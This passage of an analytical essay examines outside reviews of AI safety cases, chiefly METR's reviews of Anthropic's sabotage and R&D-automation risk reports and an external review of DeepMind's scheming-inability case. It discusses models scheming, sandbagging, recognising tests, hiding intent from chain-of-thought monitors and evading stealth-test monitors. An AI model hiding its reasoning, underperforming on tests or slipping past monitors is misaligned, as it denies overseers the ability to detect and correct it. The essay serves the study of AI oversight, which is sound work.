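- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one interaction to the next.

Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

METR began its official review on August 20, 2025, when Anthropic sent a draft to a small METR team and marked the passages it planned to redact. A few METR staff had already commented on earlier drafts as individuals. The team could discuss the material with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. Anthropic soon added a draft of a parallel review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team. METR also got permission to talk to Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, about what Apollo had seen when testing an early version of Opus 4.

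METR then asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist. This was a list of ten assumptions that METR wanted to make in its analysis but could not easily check from outside. METR had used a similar list with OpenAI a little earlier, and in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) it credited OpenAI's answers with increasing its confidence that its test results for GPT-5 were not misleading. The list for Anthropic included these assumptions:

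- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce the abilities METR cared about.
- Nobody had seen the model play dumb in evaluations at any point in its training.
- Nobody had directly trained the model's written reasoning to look legible or win human approval.
- METR's access was good enough to get roughly the best performance that Anthropic had seen.
- Researchers knew of nothing else that was essential for judging how dangerous the model could be.

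Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain why. METR published the assumptions but could not publish the answers.

The checklist's questions put Anthropic on record about facts that METR was going to rely on. If an answer later proved false, everyone would know that Anthropic had given it. A mediator's questions rarely have this effect. When a mediator asks a father whether he has thought about the bus ride, for example, the father can think it over and answer however he likes.

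METR also tried to make false answers harder to give. It asked Anthropic to let its employees read the completed checklist, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also asked to interview employees who had not read the checklist and compare their accounts with the company's. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers with relevant knowledge, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time the review came out, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account did not differ substantially from Anthropic's answers. The design is sensible because people who answer separately can't easily match their stories, but one interview with a volunteer is a very small test of it.

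### A question that changed the answer

After reading the draft and the checklist, METR asked for more detail in five areas. It asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, what Anthropic had seen of a "deceptive AI" persona in early snapshots of the model, and how it had calculated the growth in computing power between models. It also asked how far training might have distorted the model's written reasoning, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic replied partly in writing and partly in calls. METR could not directly verify the computing figures, and it relied on Anthropic's statement that nobody had reported a relevant breach of its safety policy.

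The question about written reasoning had the clearest effect. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and Anthropic monitored this text for signs of bad intent. The text is useful evidence only if it reflects how the model reaches its answers. If a developer penalises a model in training for writing down suspicious thoughts, the model may learn to leave them out without changing how it acts. METR therefore needed to know how much of this training pressure Anthropic had applied.

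Anthropic first answered on the checklist that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that it might not have been. Anthropic revised parts of the risk report and later published information about the matter when it released a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

METR asked this question because it did not know the answer, not to imply a finding. Anthropic turned out not to know either. A facilitative mediator would likewise ask an informed question and leave the party to investigate. Nobody outside Anthropic could have found the error by reading the draft more carefully.

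But METR then used the new answer to support a criticism of Anthropic. One of the significant issues in the published review is that Opus 4 might pursue bad goals without writing about them in its reasoning, particularly if training had pushed it to hide such thoughts. METR added that, according to Anthropic's unpublished answers, training had applied some pressure of this kind. Anthropic had a reason to be guarded, like a parent whose mediator reports to the judge, but it corrected itself anyway. It had little to lose, because METR still agreed with its conclusion and no regulator was waiting for the result. A developer whose release depended on the answer might check its answers less carefully.

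### From 23 issues to 12

An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version lists nine minor and three significant ones. Some of the issues in the published version were new, so METR must have removed more than 11 of the original 23. METR explained that Anthropic's revisions had dealt with many of its points, including some it had raised in conversation or other correspondence. It gave both sets of totals in a footnote but did not list the issues it had removed, so readers can tell that the August draft was weaker than the final report but not which parts were weaker.

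The possibility of unwritten bad goals was one of three significant issues that remained. The second was that Opus 4 might recognise a test and behave better during it, which researchers call evaluation awareness. METR thought Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule this out. The third was that Anthropic had argued that particular kinds of sabotage were too complex for Opus 4 without explaining how it had judged their complexity. METR pointed out that existing models might be able to carry out sabotage at a company that took no precautions.

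Even so, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, largely because Opus 4 wasn't very capable and earlier models had given no cause for alarm. It recommended that Anthropic record incidents more thoroughly and share them with reviewers, test its monitors on models deliberately trained to misbehave, and consider removing discussions of scheming from its training data. Anthropic could refuse these recommendations without penalty. METR had also proposed that Anthropic avoid putting unnecessary pressure on its models' written reasoning, and its published review noted that Anthropic had since suggested steps in that direction.

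METR also assessed the redactions. It asked whether Anthropic had described them accurately, whether the stated reasons were good, whether the redactions fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether the hidden text mattered to any of METR's disagreements. It found the redactions reasonable but recommended that Anthropic summarise some hidden information about how it had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between models. Anthropic then stated in the public report that it had given METR an estimate of the growth in computing power, but it did not publish the estimate.

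### Two versions of a review

Anthropic's next sabotage report was about Claude Opus 4.6, and METR reviewed it in three weeks. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic sent a draft on February 11, METR returned a draft review on February 25 after asking more than two dozen questions, and Anthropic sent a revised report on March 3. Unlike in 2025, METR then published separate reviews of the February and March reports, with a list of every issue it had removed between the two. METR recommended reading the February review because it covered the report as METR first received it.

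Anyone can therefore compare the ratings before and after the revision. METR agreed in both versions that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its rating changed most for the first of Anthropic's four general claims, that its training practices were relatively unlikely to give a model dangerous goals. In February METR mostly agreed with the claim but saw significant issues in the reasoning, while in March it agreed outright and rated the reasoning sufficient. After the revision, METR dropped its objection that Anthropic mainly discussed goals that arise from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, although such goals might also arise in other kinds of training. METR was uncertain in both versions about another claim, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests.

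METR and Anthropic settled some other objections in private correspondence. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much less likely than earlier models to refuse to help with AI safety research, and METR wanted to know why. METR withdrew the issue after Anthropic explained, but readers are not told what the explanation was.

Anthropic's candour in private could also work against it. Anthropic told METR that there were methodological problems with an experiment testing whether the model could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, and that the model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

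### The survey of 16 employees

The May 2026 review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, is the most critical of the first three. It covers one section of a broader risk report dated February 2026. Anthropic argued there that Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The main worry is that an AI able to do AI research could speed up AI progress. Anthropic also used the automation of AI research as an early proxy for automation in other fields, and reasoned that a model that could not easily replace Anthropic's entry-level researchers was not close to automating research in general.

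Anthropic needed evidence for this, but Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of the relevant automated tests that the results were no longer very informative. The company's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

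METR objected mainly to the survey's answer options. The most sceptical was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the survey would have given the same result if all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%. It could support the claim that staff thought automation was less likely than not, but Anthropic needed it to support the claim that the risk was very low.

The small number of respondents was a lesser problem. If the 16 were a random sample of Anthropic's researchers and all had rejected the idea, the calculation used for the 50 clean trials would show, at 95% confidence, only that no more than about 17% of all its researchers accepted it. That figure would still measure staff opinion, not the model's abilities. Because of its controlled trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, METR doubted that people estimate such effects well. It especially doubted their guesses about the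 upper limits of a model they had not used for long.

The survey's wording may also have pushed the answers downward. Anthropic told employees at the start that it would use the survey to help rule in or rule out "ASL-4", a level in its safety policy that requires stronger protections. In the table with the crucial question, Anthropic wrote that it wanted to understand abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR saw nothing improper in explaining the survey's purpose, but thought the framing might anchor employees to a reassuring answer.

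Five of the 16 had not given the reassuring answer at first. Three had said that a replacement was likely within three months, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five to clarify what they meant, and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not follow up in the same way with the other eleven, some of whom might also have misread the question, so the follow-up could only make the result more reassuring. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

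METR then learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never said the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic had decided that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. METR proposed a more accurate summary: one participant did not directly answer, and the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after follow-up.

METR had also discussed the survey in its March review of the sabotage report. It criticized Anthropic's summary as somewhat overstated, but also wrote that all five employees had changed their answers to negative ones after the follow-up. Some weeks later, METR discovered that this was wrong about one of them. It had no access to the individual conversations and had relied on Anthropic's description of them. Both errors concern a single answer, but they show how easily an outside review can repeat a developer's mistake,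 and that a second round of questions can catch it.

### Right for other reasons

Beyond the survey, METR objected that full automation of AI research was the wrong thing to rule out, because AI progress could still become dangerously fast if people only chose the direction of research while AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results. METR also asked for an explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds, such as research on weapons. These objections broaden the problem in the sense of Riskin's neglected axis, since even a perfect survey would not have answered either of them.

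METR agreed overall that the risk was very low, but it found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this. METR's own tests of Opus 4.6 had persuaded it, as had months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any risky field of science. If METR had seen only the evidence that Anthropic originally presented, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

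METR's grading is misleading here. It recorded no critical issues, so someone who looked only at the table of ratings might think that Anthropic's argument had flaws but still supported its conclusion. METR stated that without the outside evidence it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have called some of the issues critical if the reply had been inadequate. The ratings reflected METR's confidence in the conclusion, but readers had to read the text to learn that this confidence came from the outside evidence rather than Anthropic's argument.

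Months of public use are good evidence about a model, but nobody has that evidence when deciding whether to release it. If a regulator had required a supported claim before Opus 4.6 could be released, a finding that the report did not support its conclusion would have counted against release, and METR could not have pointed to a safe record of public use. METR would also have been less confident in its March verdict if people had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. A review published after release can show whether the developer was right, but the release decision depends on whether the developer had good enough grounds at the time.

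Based on these criticisms, METR recommended that Anthropic survey more employees, describe how much each had used the model, word the questions neutrally, and either add an answer option such as "Very unlikely (<1% chance)" or let people write in any percentage. METR also recommended tracking earlier signs of acceleration, such as how efficiently new algorithms use computing power.

### Whether revision helps the argument or the verdict

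METR sent Anthropic its list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft review on April 14. On April 27 it sent two versions of the review, the original, which assessed the risk report as it then stood, and an updated one that accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR again recommended the original to readers.

The following table shows the number of issues before and after revision in each of the first three reviews.

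| Review | Before revision | After revision | METR's view of the main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 17 minor, 6 significant | 9 minor, 3 significant | Agreed |
| March 2026 | 15 minor, 8 significant | 9 minor, 6 significant | Agreed |
| May 2026 | 4 minor, 5 significant | 3 minor, 4 significant | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate |

The number of issues fell every time, which could mean that the argument had improved, METR had become more lenient, or both. The individual cases suggest that the explanation depends on why each issue went away.

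In some cases the argument did improve. The inquiry into training pressure made the report more accurate by correcting a false belief, even though the correction weakened Anthropic's case. An auditor who refused to discuss drafts, for fear of becoming too friendly with the developer, would have reviewed a report that contained the error.

In the original version of its review, METR had a significant issue with how Anthropic presented its evidence, because of the miscounted survey answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the count and to add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements in the question. In the updated version, METR had no issues with the presentation. The correction made the report more accurate but gave no new reason to think the risk was low. Someone who read only the updated review would see the milder assessment, even though fifteen negative answers support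 the conclusion, if anything, slightly less well than sixteen.

METR withdrew some issues after private correspondence. These issues may have had good answers, but the public argument is no stronger than before, and readers have to trust METR's judgement of answers they haven't seen. METR deserves credit for marking these cases in the March reviews when it could have silently deleted them.

Revision therefore softened the public verdict, though mostly in individual claims. In May, both versions contained METR's central finding that the evidence was inadequate. There is no sign that Anthropic bargained for a better conclusion, as a party in mediation might accept a lower figure in exchange for faster payment. But outsiders could not have compared the verdicts if METR had published only the later version, as it did in October 2025.

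Publishing both versions mainly gives developers a reason to submit careful drafts. If an auditor publishes only its final opinion, a developer can submit a careless draft, fix the holes the auditor finds and still get a clean review. If the original review is also public, the careless draft counts against the developer. Readers can also see how much difference the auditor made and credit the developer for what it fixed. Publishing both versions also helps when an auditor has suggested a repair and must then judge it, because readers can see the argument as it was before the auditor got involved.

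This has limits. The "original" is only the first draft that the developer formally submits. METR staff had commented informally on earlier drafts in 2025, and a developer that wants to avoid a bad first review can seek more informal comments before submitting. METR also wrote the updated May review before seeing the changes, so part of it assessed a version of the report that did not yet exist. METR promised another update if the public version differed in a way that affected its opinion.

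### What Anthropic could have stopped

Anthropic had some influence over what METR published, because their nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit each review to Anthropic before publication. In 2025 Anthropic made no changes, and METR reported an informal understanding that the process was meant to prevent leaks of confidential information, not to approve conclusions about safety. In March 2026 METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had scaled up Opus 4.6. In May Anthropic redacted nothing.

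In both 2026 reviews, however, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. METR explained that the two organisations were still piloting the process, and said it wanted future reviews to allow only redactions. Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if one never appeared. Anthropic did not use the veto on these reviews, and it allowed METR to publish a finding that its evidence was inadequate. But even an unused veto gives an auditor a reason to word criticism mildly, because the developer could block the whole document. Publishing two versions doesn't protect against this, since a veto could have covered both and neither would show stronger wording that the auditor had avoided.

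The terms have varied since then. In September 2026, METR (2026) assessed the AI research abilities of a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic could edit METR's draft summary before METR signed off on it. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) carried out a lighter review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic still had its veto but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. By then, Anthropic had announced employee-like access for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which replaced the earlier terms for later work.

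The reviews also depend on Anthropic's good faith. METR could compare the checklist with one employee's account, examine sample data and notice when two documents disagreed, but it could not search Anthropic's files for what the company had left out. METR caught only errors that Anthropic admitted or helped to uncover when asked. A company that wanted to deceive METR could have given consistent but false answers to the same questions, and these methods would probably not have exposed it.

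*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its staff are too close to Anthropic, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges notes that accountants with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

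The May review is some evidence against the charge that METR goes easy on Anthropic, since a captive reviewer would be unlikely to criticize the survey so thoroughly. But METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in all three of the early reviews, though Anthropic may well have been right each time. Nobody has yet seen what happens when METR thinks a model is dangerous and Anthropic wants to release it. METR has no authority to enforce its findings and has never claimed any, but the findings can still be sound.

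Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, has a different doubt about such reviews. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' claims about loss of control are mostly too vague to verify or disprove, and that outsiders would do more good by producing new evidence than by checking safety cases. METR produced some new evidence in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Cotra also wants evaluators to publish their evidence, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators and companies find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. The two-version reviews partly serve this purpose, because they expose METR's reasoning to criticism along with Anthropic's.

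Deeper access has made this harder. In November 2026 METR returned to the subject of automated research in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covered Anthropic's August risk report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one reason for the disagreement. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic said it was plausible that the overall figure exceeded two, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". An auditor without the private version could not have made that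 comparison. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, while leaving METR's main conclusions unchanged.

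## An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

METR learned much of what it knew about Anthropic's models by asking Anthropic. In April 2026 a different group reviewed a Google DeepMind safety case almost entirely from published documents. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) describe the review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They wanted to find out whether such a review was worth doing and to advise others on how to do one.

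Six people each worked on the review about one day a week for three months, or about four person-months in total. Between them they knew system safety, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, though some had not worked on safety cases before. DeepMind clarified the intent behind its main claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, and the reviewers report no other contact.

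DeepMind published the case in May 2025 and expected it to cover Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its leading model, and that model's immediate successors for about four months. By the time of the review in April 2026, that period was long over, and DeepMind had already issued a safety report on a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro. Like METR's first three reviews, this one came too late to influence the release.

### The argument under review

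A model schemes if it covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm this way, and the argument had two premises:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model (one with unintended aims) would need both top human-level stealth, meaning the skill to get around oversight, and basic situational awareness, meaning enough knowledge of itself and its surroundings to exploit them.
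- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. The evidence was its poor performance on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

DeepMind based the first premise on a comparison with employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to do either.

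The reviewers praised the case's clear claim, thoughtful tests and unusually open discussion of its weak points. But they objected to the argument that a model can't cause harm if it lacks at least one of two abilities, stealth and situational awareness. That holds only if the model needs both, and the reviewers thought either might be enough, because a model without situational awareness could find the relevant facts in its prompt, and a model without stealth could persuade staff to relax their oversight. If so, DeepMind would have to show that the model lacked both abilities, and the reviewers recommended rewriting the argument that way.

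### Fixing the claim and modelling the system

The team used a method called Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) proposed for safety-critical systems in general. Bloomfield also co-wrote the review, so the team had expert help with the method, but its good opinion of the method is not independent evidence that the method works.

Assurance 2.0 arranges a case as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims beneath it and evidence at the bottom. The smaller claims should logically guarantee the larger one wherever possible. If they only make it likely, the author has to mark the gap. This makes the wording of the main claim very important, so the reviewers started there.

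DeepMind's diagram stated that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The supporting argument addressed only scheming, but the claim also covered a model that did damage openly or by mistake. The reviewers understood the broad wording to be deliberate, because DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model schemed. In that case, the conclusion depended on DeepMind's oversight as well as the model's limited capabilities. DeepMind was also vague about the scope of deployment. "Internal deployment" might mean deployment to its own staff or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Android, Search and Google Cloud.

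Next, the reviewers described the system that the claim was about. A deployed model comes with a memory, tools, access rules, monitors, software that assembles its prompts, and people who assign and check its work. Their description had eleven such components, but DeepMind's tests had examined only the model itself. The other components can make up for what the model lacks, for instance if the memory gradually accumulates facts about the company's network. DeepMind had not published a description of the real system, so the reviewers had to work out a plausible one.

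They then traced four paths to severe harm. In two of them, the company's defences weaken first, either because a misaligned model plants flaws in safety software or because staff rely on AI until they no longer understand their own systems. In the other two, a model does the damage directly, either because it is misaligned or because an employee has given it too much access. In one scenario, an engineer lets a coding agent change live systems. A colleague approves a change without noticing that it is risky, and the new settings later bring down services for Google Cloud's customers.

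The agent in that scenario needs neither stealth nor situational awareness, so the scenario contradicts DeepMind's claim as worded. But it is not an objection to a claim limited to scheming, and DeepMind could have answered it by adding a few words to the claim.

The reviewers also used the paths to decide how demanding to be. They considered how bad the harm could be, how many people and systems it could reach, and whether anyone could stop it once it began. They concluded that the case needed the most rigorous kind of support. DeepMind had not published such an assessment.

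### Twenty defeaters, half of them already known

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two kinds of defeater. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak for the claim, as when 50 clean trials are too few to establish a break-out rate below 1%. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a log of the agent breaking out. The safety case's author has to answer each defeater or knowingly accept it as a residual doubt. Until then, according to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the case is incomplete and does not support its main claim.

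Two reviewers each took one branch of DeepMind's argument, checked every step and then criticised each other's work. They listed 20 defeaters. DeepMind had already acknowledged ten of them, including that AI might act too fast for human overseers, that the stealth tests might not resemble real sabotage, and that the human scores used for comparison were few and noisy. The reviewers added others, such as the lack of any evidence about how well DeepMind's human reviewers and monitors performed.

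On half the list, the two sides agreed there was a problem but disagreed about what followed from it. DeepMind thought its case would hold in the near future anyway. The reviewers replied that DeepMind had neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why it was acceptable. This is a fair criticism of a case for releasing a model, though research papers normally list their limitations frankly and aren't expected to resolve them all.

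The length of the list is not a good measure of the case. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal to express confidence as the number of defeaters (doubts about the case) resolved out of the total, but notes that nobody has defined how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. Under this proposal, a doubt about an arbitrary pass mark would count the same as a doubt about whether the model was deliberately failing its tests.

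### Would the result be as likely if the claim were false?

Assurance 2.0 weighs evidence by asking how much more probable it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. For evidence *e* and claim *c*, one measure that Bloomfield and Rushby describe is

(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)).

It is positive if the evidence favours the claim, near zero if the evidence fits both possibilities about equally well, and negative if it favours the opposite.

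Suppose the agent from the earlier example breaks out either 0.5% of the time, which makes the developer's claim true, or 2% of the time, which makes it false. The probability of fifty clean trials is 78% if the claim is true and 36% if it is false. Such a result is only about twice as likely if the claim is true, and the measure is 0.36. For 299 clean trials, the probabilities are 22% and 0.24%, and the measure rises to 0.98.

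More trials do not help if the agent can recognise a test and act safely until it ends, because an agent that would break out in real use passes as easily as one that would not. This is why the reviewers gave so much weight to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of a dangerous ability. They found that DeepMind had acknowledged the possibility but had not offered an argument for ruling it out.

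The reviewers used verbal ratings because probabilities would have been too subjective and the tests overlapped. The two people who did this part found that it made them look at the evidence from several angles, but they did not find the ratings themselves directly useful.

| Claim in DeepMind's case | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth needed for real scheming | Moderate |
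| The model does worse than humans on the stealth tests | Moderate |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| The model fails the situational awareness tests | Moderate |
| A model that fails those tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

The evidence mostly gave moderate support to claims about the tests and weak support to claims about what the model could do in deployment. Most of the support came from two stealth tests. In one, the model had to cover up its own traces, and in the other, it had to word forbidden content so that a monitor would miss it. The model did badly on both, as one would expect if it had little stealth ability. Two other stealth tests counted slightly against DeepMind's case. In one, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection.

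The reviewers thought the eleven situational awareness tests amounted to about three distinct tests, since nine of them required the model to notice that it could not finish a task without editing a configuration file. A model could also fail such a test because it used its tools badly or gave up too soon, even if it understood its situation well.

The reviewers also raised an objection that applies to any developer's tests: a system capable of severe harm typically has to show a failure probability of around one in a billion. By the calculation used for the 50 trials, that would take about three billion independent trials without a failure. Testing from the outside can't provide this, so the reviewers asked for other kinds of evidence, such as how the company controls changes to its models and who has the authority to stop a release. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan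 (2026) make a similar criticism of AI safety cases in general, pointing out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that the absence of crashes in tests would not be enough.

### A software outage and a trading error

The reviewers' most direct criticism was of the comparison with employees. DeepMind's diagram included the premise that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and listed "threat modelling and examples" as support. The reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph of reasoning by analogy.

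The reviewers offered three counterexamples, mentioning one at the French bank Société Générale only in passing and concentrating on two they considered especially clear. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither incident required exceptional stealth, because one bad change had passed through the ordinary controls.

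Both incidents were accidents, while DeepMind was worried about deliberate sabotage. They still count against the premise, because controls that miss an honest mistake would probably also miss a deliberate change that looked like one. But they do not show how often a saboteur would go undetected, or whether a model that tried repeatedly could avoid attention without considerable stealth. The premise needs more support than DeepMind gave it, though it could still be roughly right about scheming.

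Of these two incidents, only the CrowdStrike outage also meets the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, which requires losses above $1 billion or large-scale casualties. Knight Capital lost less than $500 million.

### Who decides what counts as severe

The reviewers had to write that definition because DeepMind's case did not contain one. In another paper, DeepMind had described severe harms as incidents that significantly harm humanity, excluded harms that happen regularly, and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers replied that society has not agreed on a threshold, so a developer that claims its model can't cause severe harm has to say how much harm it means.

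They counted a harm as severe if a single incident caused more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They took these figures from New York's RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety, and from a scale used by Britain's National Protective Security Authority.

The CrowdStrike outage is severe by the reviewers' definition, but DeepMind could reasonably deny that it significantly harmed humanity, so one of the best counterexamples to DeepMind's premise depends on a threshold that DeepMind never accepted. Golann and Aaron thought it risky for mediators to judge a dispute by their own standards, but an auditor may have no alternative when the developer leaves a key term undefined and is not available to explain it. The reviewers handled this properly by stating their definition and its source. They could also have applied a second, higher threshold to show which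 findings depended on the first.

The reviewers made a similar choice about the purpose of the case, deciding to apply the standard for a deployment decision. They could not tell if DeepMind had used the case to decide whether to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or had meant it as exploratory research. When each member of the team wrote down possible purposes, the combined list had 14 entries. DeepMind cited the case in the document that accompanied the model, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) still called the company's approach to misalignment "exploratory".

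The reviewers therefore concluded only that the case was inadequate if DeepMind relied on it to release the model. The review does not establish that DeepMind did so, so it would be unfair to quote its list of gaps as proof of a reckless release. The stricter standard was still reasonable for an exercise meant to teach people how to review deployment cases. The reviewers also acknowledged that the gaps reflected the state of the whole field.

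### Trying to show that the system is unsafe

The reviewers approached the case "with the mindset of trying to show" that the system was not safe to deploy. They took this idea from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who recommends it as a remedy for confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as supporting what one already believes. The people who write a safety case look for reasons the system is safe, and a reviewer who looks for the same reasons will probably miss the same problems.

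The reviewers went well beyond the role of Riskin's evaluative mediator, who assesses both sides, because they took a side before they had read the case. A mediator who did that would have to withdraw. Taking a side is easier to justify when reviewing a safety case, because the developer already argues for it and the people who would bear the harm usually have no advocate.

The method has its own bias, because critics who look for faults in a long technical argument will nearly always find some. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that one strong defeater is enough to refute a case, while its author must answer every defeater, and that a team working quite independently may raise irrelevant ones. Feakins and colleagues warn that in older industries, authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected "risk cases", which argue that a system is dangerous and which their inventors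 meant to replace safety cases.

The reviewers limited this bias by arguing only that DeepMind's main claim was unsupported. Bloomfield and Rushby define a counter-case as an argument that the main claim is false, which here would mean that the model could cause severe harm. The reviewers' three counter-cases argued instead that DeepMind had not justified its reliance on test results, on human oversight, and on evidence about the model without evidence about the organisation behind it. Gemini 2.5 Pro could have been safe even if all three were correct.

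The reviewers were also more even-handed in judging the evidence than in searching for problems. An auditor can search for defeaters as an opponent would and then ask how likely each piece of evidence would be if the developer were right. The reviewers rated several of DeepMind's claims as moderately supported, which they probably would not have done if they had only been collecting objections.

For many defeaters, they also suggested a repair, such as narrowing the main claim or testing the model together with its tools. DeepMind was free to ignore these recommendations.

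### What the distance cost

Working from public documents protected the reviewers' judgement. Unlike METR, which relied on Anthropic for confidential access, they needed none from DeepMind, so DeepMind had little to withdraw if it disliked the result. They still relied on developers' willingness to publish safety cases. They worried that criticism might discourage this, and said they had tried to keep theirs constructive.

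The drawback was that the reviewers often could not distinguish missing work from unpublished work. They had no list of hazards, no description of the deployed system and no account of the oversight, and they acknowledged that DeepMind might have had some of these internally. Many of their findings are therefore about what DeepMind showed the public. Such findings help a reader decide whether to trust the published case, but they are weaker evidence about whether DeepMind's own decision was sound.

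The reviewers also could not make the kind of discovery that METR made when its question about training pressure led Anthropic to correct a mistake. They even had to guess whether DeepMind had used the safety case in its release decision, which DeepMind could have explained in one sentence.

They said that with closer contact they might have quickly rejected the case on grounds they had found very early, and asked for the missing material before going further. Many of their final criticisms were already in the notes team members made separately after a first reading. Early rejection would have saved them weeks of reconstructing DeepMind's system and risks, and a developer in a hurry to release a model would probably also prefer to hear about a fatal gap in the first week.

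"Reject" here would mean something like a journal returning a manuscript, with the auditor asking for more material before starting the review. If the developer had volunteered for the review, it could withdraw, so the request would be a recommendation. If the developer needed a completed review to release its model, the request would delay the release, and the auditor would have gained power over the developer by declining to start.

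Closer contact could also have made the review narrower. The reviewers had not seen DeepMind's full analysis, so they came up with their own paths to harm, which led them to the case of a coding agent that causes an outage without scheming. If DeepMind had given them a complete list of hazards at the start, they might have spent their time checking it instead.

Their advice on avoiding groupthink could help an auditor get some of both benefits. They recommend that each reviewer assess the risks, the necessary rigour and the weakest parts of a case before reading the developer's assessment or comparing notes with the rest of the team. An auditor with good access could likewise record its own view before questioning the developer's staff. If it published that first view along with the final one, as METR did with its two versions, readers could check whether the auditor had changed its mind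 because of new evidence or for some other reason.

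## Auditors placed inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case often could not tell whether DeepMind had skipped a piece of work or just not published it. An embedded assessor, who works inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff, can often find out. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both announced that they would admit such auditors, on very different terms. This access also puts auditors among the people whose argument they have to judge, for weeks or months at a time.

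### Why auditors wanted to be inside

Outside testers used to receive a model shortly before its public release, when training was over. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes what such a test misses. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a misaligned model could do serious damage in that period, for instance by corrupting the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company, including whether its monitors cover every place the model runs and how staff respond to an alarm. And a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

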